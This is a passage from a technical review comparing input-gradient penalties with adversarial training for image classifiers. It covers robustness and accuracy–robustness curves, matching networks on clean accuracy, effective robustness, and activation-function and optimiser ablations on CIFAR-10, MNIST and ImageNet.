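Their plot of accuracy against vulnerability is better evidence because it leaves out ε and so needs no conversion. The gradient penalties, single-step training and PGD training gave equivalent trade-offs. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at high strengths, so the test could distinguish at least some methods. Vulnerability also depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, whichever method produced it.

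Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty at different strengths, using single-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but it rose with gradient size in nearly the same way for all of them.

The main limitation is the small test budget, about 1.3/255. The sweep confirms the first-order prediction where it was most likely to hold, but gives no direct evidence about the usual budget of 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wanted to check the approximation and say they were not advocating one defence over another. They present the comparison only in plots, so a gap of a point or so could be hard to see.

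Another experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests how the agreement might fail. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, the gradient norm at the clean image was on average only half its typical value between that image and its attacked version. A penalty that measures the gradient at the clean image would then estimate only half the damage. They suggest that this may explain why training with iterative attacks works better in practice than with single-step attacks.

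### Whether Finlay and Oberman's penalties are competitive

Finlay and Oberman tested at 8/255, but with only two strengths per method. They trained a ResNeXt-34, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and ran four attacks on 1,000 test images, keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives their ℓ∞ results as error rates.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training hours |
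|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |

Finlay and Oberman conclude that gradient penalties are competitive with adversarial training, which they put at about 5 points better but more than twice as slow to train. However, adversarial training at 2/255 has lower error than both penalised networks in all three error columns, so a user who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose either penalty.

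The 5-point figure also applies to only one comparison, the λ = 1 penalty against adversarial training at 2/255, with a test budget of 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 beats the same penalty by 12.7 points in that test. At a test budget of 2/255, the best networks of each kind differ by only 1.7 points, which could be sampling error with 1,000 images. The claim is easier to defend as a claim about computation, because the penalty removes much of the undefended network's error in about half the time adversarial training needs.

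Finlay and Oberman also use their estimated robustness bound to argue that the penalty is competitive, but the estimates are too optimistic to support a claim that the two methods are equal. At 8/255, the estimated maximum error for the λ = 1 network is 55.30%, lower than the 58.32% for adversarial training at 8/255. However, their attacks produced 58.69% error on the penalised network, which is above that maximum. The λ = 0.1 network exceeds its bound by more at 2/255, with 24.92% error against an estimated maximum of 19.40%.

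In the ℓ2 results, the network trained with a squared ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 has a larger mean distance to the nearest adversarial example than the network adversarially trained at 8/255 (0.81 against 0.74). But the adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks, and Finlay and Oberman trained no network on ℓ2 attacks, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of training for the norm being tested. The penalised network also has a higher clean error, 20.31% against 16.33%. At the weaker settings, adversarial training does better on both measures, even though the distance is measured in the penalty's own norm. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 gives 6.17% clean error and a mean distance of 0.66, while the penalty at λ = 0.1 gives 8.03% and 0.63.

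Their ImageNet experiment has no adversarially trained network, so it can't show how the penalty compares with adversarial training. It does show that the penalty helps at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, where setting λ = 1 reduces top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) from 90.21% to 52.79%.

The penalty might do better than it did in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, both robust error rates were still falling at λ = 1, the largest value tried. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, error at 8/255 fell by 11.7 points while clean error rose by only 2.6. A stronger penalty might match adversarial training at 8/255, but it would have to lower the robust error by another 12.7 points while adding no more than 7.3 points of clean error. The networks in the table also use ReLUs, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient penalties work much better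 with smooth activation functions.

### How the test budget changes the ranking

Finlay and Oberman's λ = 1 penalty has 4.4 points less error than adversarial training at 8/255 when the test budget is 2/255, but 12.7 points more when it is 8/255. The ranking reverses somewhere between those budgets, so a test at only one budget could show a clear win for either method.

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting a network's error against the test budget to make such reversals visible. The curve starts at the clean error and never falls as the budget grows. They also defined a margin curve, which counts every change of label and starts at zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' vulnerability is one point on a margin curve.

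A robustness curve shows how one network performs across many test budgets. To plot an accuracy–robustness curve, researchers vary a method's training strength, usually keeping the test budget fixed. A full comparison needs both, because training strength alone can make robustness curves cross. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 leads the other adversarially trained network by 6.1 points at the smaller test budget and trails it by 7.9 at the larger. If the robustness curves for a penalty and adversarial training cross, it may therefore be only because one of them had the stronger setting.

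Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that error curves cross among published CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture. At a perturbation size of 1/255, adversarial training had the lowest error of four defences, 38%, and a penalty that encourages large margins under several norms had the highest, 54%. At 8/255, adversarial training had the highest error, 92%, but the margin penalty's advantage was only one point. Each network also has only one training strength. The crossing is clearer for a defence that trains against a provable worst-case loss, whose error was 5 points higher than adversarial training's at 1/255 and 19 points lower at 8/255.

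In theory, the error curves of two classifiers can cross any finite number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there is a data distribution with two classifiers such that one has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Their proof places points on a line so that the two classifiers alternately fail on new points as the budget grows. Real networks need not behave this way, but the theorem means that testing at a few budgets cannot establish a ranking at every budget. Risse and colleagues also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for a single budget.

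The choice of norm can also create or remove a crossing. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights (3, −4) and (5, 0), and their scores for the test images have the same distribution. An image with score s lies at an ℓ2 distance of s/5 from either decision boundary, so the ℓ2 curves are identical. The ℓ∞ distances are s/7 and s/5, so the classifier with weights (3, −4) is less robust under that norm. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses its robustness curve. The scaling factor differs between classifiers, so curves that cross under one norm may not cross under another.

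In a recent example, Johnson and Rim test at many budgets but train at only one strength. Under relative ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, 40-step PGD training overtakes their penalty between budgets of 0.012 and 0.014, and three-step training overtakes it between 0.020 and 0.025. The exact crossing points are uncertain because at budgets up to 0.020 the defended networks differ by at most 14 test images out of 10,000.

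Under ℓ∞ attacks, PGD training leads at every budget tested, and at 0.150 the 40-step version leads the penalty by 35 points. The curves may still cross at a smaller ℓ∞ budget, because the smallest one tested, 0.010, allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.28, or about 0.030 in relative terms, which is already beyond both ℓ2 crossings.

### When one curve dominates another

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), one network dominates another if its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both at least as high. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto frontier. One method dominates another at a given test budget if, for every network on the second method's curve, the first method has a network that dominates it.

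By this definition, adversarial training at 2/255 dominates both of Finlay and Oberman's ℓ1-penalised networks at both test budgets. But stronger penalties might perform as well as adversarial training at 8/255, so it remains open whether adversarial training dominates the penalty as a method.

Even a curve with few points can bound the gap between methods. A user could pick at random, for each image, between the two adversarially trained networks, choosing the stronger one 28% of the time. The expected clean error would then be 9.02%, the same as for the λ = 1 penalty, and the expected error at 8/255 would be at most 51.7%. If error at 8/255 falls steadily as the training budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255, a single adversarially trained network with 9.02% clean error could not have a lower error at 8/255 than the stronger network's 46.0%. Adversarial training's lead at this clean error would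 therefore be between 7.0 and 12.7 points. Training networks at more budgets would narrow that range.

### Thin grids in recent work

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tuned a margin penalty and a more complex method, DyART, on the same CIFAR-10 architecture. The penalty uses class scores and gradients at the clean image to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and increases the loss if that distance is too short. DyART runs an attack during training to find the nearest point on the boundary.

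For the penalty, they tried λ = 10, 15, 20 and 25. The largest value worked best, which suggests that the search stopped too soon. They later tried a modified penalty that weights small margins more heavily, and its robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD was 26.78% with λ = 25 and 49.26% with λ = 1,000. For DyART, they kept the original λ of 1,000 and searched only over learning rates and batch sizes, so they did not vary the strength of both methods.

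The choice of attack affected the comparison even more than the grid of λ values. Under the improved PGD, DyART had 33.52% robust accuracy and the best penalty had 49.26%. Under AutoAttack, DyART fell only to 33.24%, while the penalty fell to 0.13%. Testing more values of λ with the weaker PGD attack would have smoothed the curve but still wrongly ranked the penalty above DyART.

Limited compute means these experiments usually test only a few strengths. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports testing a regularization term added to adversarial training at weights of 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Robust accuracy was highest at 1.2, but adversarial training took too much compute to run a similar sweep for every architecture. Four points are enough to show that the term helps, but even if the curve has a single peak, they only narrow the best weight to between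 0.6 and 1.8.

### How dense the grids need to be

The training grids should be fine enough that neighbouring networks differ by much less than the gap under study. For a gap of about 5 points, a reasonable target is 2 points of robust accuracy between neighbours. In Finlay and Oberman's experiment, the 11.7-point change between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 would then need six steps, each multiplying λ by about 1.5. The 7.9-point change between training budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 would need four steps of 1.5/255. The penalty grid should continue past λ = 1 until clean error reaches about 16%, so the curves cover the same range. This requires roughly ten penalised networks and five adversarially trained ones, not counting repeats with different random seeds.

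These counts are based on the assumption that accuracy changes evenly, but it often doesn't. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of PGD training on enlarged images, clean accuracy stayed almost flat over a long range of weak settings and then fell quickly. A sensible approach is to start with widely spaced strengths, then train more networks at strengths where accuracy begins to change.

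Small test budgets need extra care because increasing training strength can eventually raise the error. At a test budget of 2/255, the error Finlay and Oberman report falls from 70.82% without a defence to 16.80% with adversarial training at 2/255, then rises to 22.86% with training at 8/255. The best training budget could be above or below 2/255, and two settings are too few to locate it.

Adding a test budget takes much less compute than adding a training strength because it requires no new networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends attacks that find the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Sorting the images by the size of that perturbation gives the whole robustness curve at once. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, an experimenter can search for the smallest successful budget for each image, as *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification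 Models* (2023) does. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness and computes it with minimum-perturbation attacks.

If researchers can test only fixed budgets, they should include values both below and above the training budget. In Risse and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the robustness curves of two networks trained with a margin penalty and adversarial training changed slope at about the training budget of 0.1. This could mean that training had pushed the decision boundary only just beyond that distance. A gradient penalty has no such threshold, so a test at exactly the training budget may favour adversarial training.

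## Experiments matched on clean accuracy

A sweep needs many networks. In a smaller experiment, the experimenter takes one adversarially trained network and looks for a penalised network with the same clean accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is 83%. The experimenter trains with the penalty at several values of λ. If λ = 0.01 gives 88% and λ = 0.1 gives 80%, the matching value probably lies between them, and a few more runs should find it. The experimenter then attacks both networks in the same way and compares their robust accuracy.

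Matching on clean accuracy would have prevented the unfair comparison in Zhang and colleagues' test of Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty. The penalised network was about ten points more accurate on clean images than the stronger TRADES network, so an experimenter matching the two would have kept raising λ until their clean accuracies were equal.

### Spectral penalties on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues matched models on clean accuracy to test the equivalence in their theorem. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They set the attack budget to the smallest value at which almost every attack on an ordinary network succeeded, which was 1.75 under the ℓ2 norm and 8/255 under ℓ∞.

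The experiments compared adversarial training with two kinds of penalty. The data-dependent penalties are those in the theorem, and they apply to the Jacobian at each training image. For ℓ2 attacks, they penalize its largest singular value (the spectral version), and for ℓ∞ attacks, the matching operator norm. The global spectral penalty instead applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, regardless of the images.

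| Architecture | Training | λ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | Ordinary | – | 93.5% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | – | 83.6% |
| | Data-dependent spectral penalty | 0.03 | 84.6% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | – | 82.9% |
| | Data-dependent operator-norm penalty | 0.03 | 83.0% |
| | Global spectral penalty | 0.0003 | 81.5% |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | – | 96.3% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | – | 91.8% |
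| | Data-dependent spectral penalty | 0.3 | 91.3% |

Roth and colleagues then plotted accuracy against attack strength. On both architectures, the network with the data-dependent spectral penalty was as robust as the adversarially trained one. The global penalty gave little protection. They report the same pattern for the ℓ∞ versions and comparable behaviour on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

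The global penalty left the network vulnerable even though it was strong enough to reduce clean accuracy by 12.0 points, compared with 9.9 for ℓ2 adversarial training. Roth and colleagues had predicted something like this because a global penalty limits the network's sensitivity throughout the input space, and they expected most of its effect to be in regions that contain no images.

The success of the data-dependent penalty is harder to interpret, because it resembles an attack. Roth and colleagues describe two versions of the spectral penalty and found this one slightly more stable numerically:

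(λ/2) ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂²

Here v is the direction that the network stretches most, which they find with ten rounds of the power method. They list a setting of ε = 1.75, which only this version uses, so training apparently evaluated the network a full attack budget away from each clean image. They also say that the penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training. Their result therefore supports the theorem but provides little evidence about penalties that use only the clean image. None of their matched networks had an input-gradient penalty.

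Roth and colleagues also trained a series of networks on blends of the two objectives, moving gradually from adversarial training to the data-dependent penalty. If the methods are interchangeable, accuracy should hardly change across the series, and they read their plot as confirming this. The blends make it less likely that the methods agreed at one setting by coincidence.

The finding that the methods are equally robust is still imprecise. The robustness curves for the seven-layer network use 2,000 test images, so each accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 points. The attack was PGD with ten steps, and Roth and colleagues checked that more steps did not change their conclusions. But every step follows the gradient of the same loss, so the test could miss gradient masking. Brooks and colleagues' margin penalty, which did well under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack, shows how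 large such an error can be.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide a better test of a clean-image penalty. For both methods, they started from the same pre-trained Swin Transformer, trained it for 100 epochs on ImageNet and attacked the resulting network with AutoAttack. They do not say that they chose the penalty weight to match clean accuracy, but the two networks' clean accuracies differed by only 0.58 points.

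| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |
| Lead of adversarial training, in points | −0.58 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 4.54 |

The two methods perform nearly equally at 1/255, and most of the difference appears between 2/255 and 4/255. This pattern would be expected if the penalty controls the slope of the loss at the clean image but not how the slope changes further away. But the small gaps may make the penalty look better than it is because, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out, adversarial training at a budget below 4/255 might have done better against the weaker attacks. They also extended the test to 32/255 with 100-step PGD, and the gap grew with the attack budget but stayed under 10 points.

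Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation, using five network passes per batch instead of eight. This comparison may be more useful to someone with a fixed amount of GPU time, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would match adversarial training's robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

### Interpolating to the same clean accuracy

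The penalised network's clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of its rival, so a fair match needs a slightly heavier penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the weight, and their most robust network, at λ = 1.4 instead of 1.2, had 76.28% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy at 4/255. The adversarially trained network's 77.20% lies between the two clean accuracies, so the match can come from a straight line:

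1. Between the two penalised networks, clean accuracy falls by 77.78 − 76.28 = 1.50 points and robust accuracy rises by 52.48 − 51.58 = 0.90. The exchange rate is 0.90/1.50 = 0.6 robust points for each clean point.
2. Reaching 77.20% means giving up 77.78 − 77.20 = 0.58 clean points, which buys 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.35 robust points.
3. The penalty would then have 51.58 + 0.35 = 51.93% robust accuracy, and the matched gap is 56.12 − 51.93 = 4.19 points.

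So matching reduces the gap from about 4.5 points to about 4.2. The paper's text gives the heavier network's clean accuracy as 76.20%, not 76.28%, but using that figure changes the matched gap by only 0.02 points.

Assuming a straight line carries little risk over such a short distance. If robust accuracy only rises as the penalty gets heavier between these two settings, the penalty's matched figure must lie between 51.58% and 52.48%, and the gap between 3.6 and 4.5 points. A user could also reach the interpolated point on average without further training, by using the network with the heavier penalty on a random 39% of images and the other network on the rest.

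A bigger worry is that the network with the heavier penalty was trained for longer. To save computation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the network with the lighter penalty for another 30 epochs. Some of the 0.90-point gain may therefore come from the extra epochs rather than the heavier penalty. If all of it does, the heavier penalty adds no robustness here and the matched gap returns to 4.5 points. A control run with 30 more epochs at λ = 1.2 would separate the two effects. Even with the extra epochs, the network with the heavier penalty used only about 81% as much computation as adversarial training (130 epochs at five passes per batch, compared with 100 epochs at eight).

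Among the weights Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried in the sweep, robust accuracy peaked at λ = 1.4, where the penalty was still 3.64 points behind adversarial training. This comparison requires no matching. Like the first-order conversion to 6/255, it suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to too light a penalty, at least with this architecture and recipe.

### Why equal clean accuracy does not mean equal strength

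Clean accuracy is an imprecise measure of the strength of adversarial training when that training is weak. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a small attack budget had about the same clean accuracy as an ordinarily trained one, but a much smaller input gradient.

Clean accuracy is almost useless for matching the strength of defences on MNIST. Johnson and Rim's four networks, including the undefended one, have clean accuracies within 0.10 points of one another, a difference of ten test images. The undefended network therefore counts as a good match for the one trained with 40-step PGD, although it is far less robust to strong attacks. Johnson and Rim suspect that clean accuracy on MNIST is saturated. With fixed settings, their penalty reduced test accuracy by 1–2 points, but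 they removed this loss by varying λ during training and using validation data to choose the best of 25 random initialisations.

Two different penalty weights can match the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the gradient penalty to improve clean accuracy, and a light penalty sometimes does. If accuracy rises with λ and then falls, a light and a heavy penalty can give the same clean accuracy but very different robustness, so the search should continue past the first match.

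A deeper objection is that clean accuracy is a result of the training method. Matching on it measures how much robustness a method delivers for each point of clean accuracy lost, which is useful to someone choosing a method. But a penalty can also reduce clean accuracy for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as an optimiser that handles second derivatives poorly. The experimenter then has to choose a smaller λ to get a match, and the penalty looks weaker than it would with a better optimiser. This is a flaw if the question is whether a network can learn something from attacked images that it cannot learn from a penalty, and tuning λ more finely will not fix it.

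The loss of clean accuracy from robust training also depends on the architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, reports that ℓ∞ training lowers clean accuracy by 4.8 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 to 20 points on ImageNet. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training at the same ℓ2 budget reduced clean accuracy by 9.9 points in the small network and 4.5 in the WideResNet, and the matching λ differed by a factor of ten between the two. A match between different architectures would therefore mean little, and a λ that gives a match on one architecture may be far from a match on another.

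### How close the match has to be, and on which images

A leftover difference in clean accuracy distorts the comparison by roughly that difference times the exchange rate, the points of robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost. This rate varies widely. In the Swin experiment it was 0.6, so a mismatch of 0.58 points distorted the comparison by only about a third of a point. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a much lower rate for ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Raising the training budget to 10/255 partway through training reduced clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91%, a rate of 0.04. At that rate, even a mismatch of several points would hardly affect the comparison.

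Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper stretch of the trade-off in *ExGrad*, where they trained CIFAR-10 models with TRADES at three penalty weights. Going from the lightest weight to the next gained 2.02 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.73 points of clean accuracy, or about 2.8 robust points per clean point. This rate is rough because clean accuracy at the lightest weight varied by nearly 2 points between runs. Still, a one-point mismatch in clean accuracy on this stretch could decide the comparison.

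Clean accuracy also depends on the checkpoint. With the larger budget, ReBAT's clean accuracy was 77.57% at its best checkpoint and 78.82% at the end of training, so two experimenters who used different checkpoints would look for different values of λ.

The search for λ should use validation images that play no part in the final test. Roth and colleagues matched their networks on the test set. At a clean accuracy of 83% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so any close match on those images is partly luck. Worse, an experimenter who also sees the robust accuracies might unintentionally choose the match that favours one method. Roth and colleagues tried 14 values of λ, each about three times the last, and write that they report the best-performing models from the search, but they do not explain how that fits with choosing λ to match clean accuracy.

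It is better to choose λ on held-out training data and report both test accuracies, even if they no longer match exactly. Interpolation can correct for a small remaining difference.

### Reporting the matched point with the curve

A comparison matched at one clean accuracy may not hold at another. The usual solution is to report the whole accuracy–robustness curve and mark the matched point on it. Readers can then quote the result at that point and use the curve to check whether it is typical. Anyone who has run a sweep can also find a matched point without further training.

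Ye and colleagues' results let us compare TRADES with ordinary PGD training at matched clean accuracy. Both used a small WideResNet and a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES needs an attack during training, so this comparison doesn't test a clean-image penalty, but the same method would apply to one. The weights correspond to 1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation, and the last row is interpolated from the two rows above it.

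| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, weight 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| TRADES at 83.00% clean | 83.00% | 52.86% | 49.76% |

At equal clean accuracy, TRADES leads adversarial training by 0.6 points under AutoAttack and trails by about the same amount under PGD, so the winner depends on the attack even after careful matching. The choice of weight also matters. Under AutoAttack, comparing only at weight 3 would have put TRADES 1.6 points behind. Neither matched result is close to the leads of 2 and 9 points that came from pairing Zhang and colleagues' networks, though the architectures and training recipes differ.

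*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design to compare defences for the language model Llama3-8B. In place of clean accuracy, it measures compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. The paper varies a penalty weight and the number of attack steps in training, plots robustness against compliance, and compares the methods at several levels of compliance. The proposed defence, DAT, was more robust than earlier ones at the same compliance, which a single matched point could have shown for only one level.

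Recent experiments that deliberately match a clean-image penalty with adversarial training on clean accuracy are hard to find. Johnson and Rim's networks have similar clean accuracy, but so do nearly all networks on that dataset. The 2024 Swin experiment is still the most informative for natural images, but it did not sweep adversarial training budgets. Its matched gap of 4.2 points therefore comes from varying only the penalty's strength. The experiment doesn't show what adversarial training would achieve at 77.78% or 80% clean accuracy.

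### Effective robustness and combined scores

Research on distribution shift, where the test images come from a different source than the training images, accounts for clean accuracy in a related way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that those with higher accuracy on the standard test set usually had higher accuracy on shifted images too. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model does better on the shifted images only because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

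To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β through models that have had no robustness training. β(x) is the accuracy on shifted images that one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(standard accuracy)

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above what their standard accuracy predicted. But their standard accuracy was so much lower that the ResNet-50 versions did 8.5 points worse on the video frames than models without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, and ask for both measures to be positive.

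The formula does not carry over directly to adversarial attacks, because clean accuracy does not predict the robustness of undefended networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested three undefended networks with clean accuracies from 76.35% to 86.13%, and all three had 0% robust accuracy at 4/255. With these networks as the baseline, β is zero at every clean accuracy, so effective robustness equals robust accuracy.

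A more useful baseline is the curve for one of the two methods being compared. If β describes adversarially trained networks at many budgets, a penalised network's effective robustness is its robust accuracy minus the value of β at its clean accuracy. The Swin interpolation instead uses two penalised networks as the baseline, which gives adversarial training an effective robustness of 4.2 points.

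The correction also changes direction. In Taori and colleagues' data, β rises with standard accuracy, so a more accurate model is compared with a higher baseline. Along a curve of training strengths, β usually falls as clean accuracy rises, so the correction should favour the network with higher clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues at one point put the advantage of adversarial training at 5.1 points, although their table gives 4.54. The larger figure probably comes from comparing how much accuracy each network loses under attack, which is 26.20 points for the penalised network and 21.08 for the adversarially trained one. That calculation counts the penalised network's extra clean accuracy against it and so widens the gap, whereas matching on clean accuracy narrows it.

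Some researchers avoid matching by combining clean and robust accuracy into one score. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses their harmonic mean. This is convenient for ranking, but it assumes a trade-off between the two that nobody has measured. For clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, losing one clean point cancels a gain of about (r/c)² robust points. Near the Swin results, that gain is about 0.45 points, regardless of the trade-off the networks could actually achieve.

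In a second experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, the penalised network had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the adversarially trained one had 69.81% and 42.05%. The harmonic mean is 52.5% for both, but it doesn't show which method would be more robust at the same clean accuracy. The clean accuracies are 7.9 points apart, so matching them at 69.81% would take a heavier penalty. The penalised network would then be the more robust of the two if it gained more than 0.31 robust points on average for each clean point lost, and the less robust if it gained fewer. The rates in this section range from 0.04 to 2.8, so either result is possible.

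Both networks are also weak for their architecture. On the same kind of network, ReBAT reached 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack, far above both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the adversarial training budget as 4, half the test budget, but this may be a label left over from the ImageNet experiment. Because the adversarial baseline is so far below what the architecture can achieve, even a perfect match on clean accuracy would mostly compare two training recipes.

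## Ablations and sampling error: what else must be held equal

Two networks with the same attack budget and clean accuracy can still differ in settings that are part of neither method, such as the activation function, the optimiser and the length of training. Several of these settings can change robust accuracy by more than the 4-point gap between the penalty and adversarial training on the Swin Transformer. An ablation measures the effect of one setting by changing only that setting. In a comparison of two methods, the experimenter has to make the change under both, because a setting can have a large effect under one and almost none under the other.

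### Smooth activations and the gradient penalty

Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged but has a kink at zero, whereas GeLU and SiLU have a similar overall shape but bend smoothly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the kink on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, an image network that normally uses ReLU:

1. They took a pre-trained network and replaced every ReLU with GeLU in one copy and SiLU in another. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the networks for three epochs. The ReLU network got the same fine-tuning with the same random seed.
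2. They trained one copy of each network with the gradient penalty and another with three-step PGD, using the same 50-epoch recipe.
3. They kept batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, in evaluation mode throughout, so that it could not blur the effect of the activation.
4. They attacked all six networks with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust | Robust lead of adversarial training |
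|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% | 24.78 |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% | 2.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% | 2.82 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raises robust accuracy by 23.2 points for the penalty and 1.0 point for adversarial training. Testing only with ReLU would therefore suggest that the penalty had failed, even though with GeLU it is close behind adversarial training in robust accuracy and has slightly better clean accuracy.

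The kink matters because training with the penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. Suppose one unit contributes 3 · ReLU(2x + b) to a class score, with x = 1 and b = −1.9. The unit's input is 0.1, so the slope of the score with respect to x is 3 × 2 = 6. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to zero. But the slope stays at 6 until the unit switches off, so its derivative with respect to b is zero and gradient descent on the penalty does not lower b. With a smooth activation, the slope falls gradually as b falls, so gradient descent can reduce the slope by lowering b.

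A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights or changing its predicted probabilities, but shrinking the weights also makes images harder to classify, which may be why clean accuracy collapsed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a more general explanation: the gradients of a ReLU network are not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower a penalty on them. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it needs only first derivatives. PGD uses the input gradient to find an attacked image, but training then treats that image as fixed.

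The ablation does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's penalty gave ReLU networks some protection. This may be partly because it measures the loss at two nearby points and so can detect a kink between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report only one penalty weight for the ReLU network, and a smaller weight might have preserved more of both kinds of accuracy.

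### Optimisers and warm-up

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, even with smooth activations, performance under the penalty crashed if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training and ends up about a hundred times smaller than in an ordinary network. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so a learning rate that suits the end of training may be far too high at the beginning. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which compensates for much of the change.

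Adversarial training can favour the opposite choice. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 48.51% with ordinary momentum, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They used a single starting learning rate for the two adaptive optimisers, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference. The Swin recipe performs well in adversarial training with AdamW, which suggests that the best optimiser depends on the architecture and the rest of the recipe.

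For the Swin penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues halved the main learning rate and set the warm-up rate, where the learning rate starts before climbing over the first epochs, to 0.00001. They describe this warm-up rate as relatively small, but it is ten times the adversarial recipe's. For the ResNet-50 penalty, they used the adversarial recipe's learning rates, so the gap of 2.6 points might shrink with tuning.

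### How sharply an activation should bend

Smoothness alone does not determine how well an activation works for adversarial training either. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Yu, Su and Zhu varied how sharply the activation bends. One of their functions is

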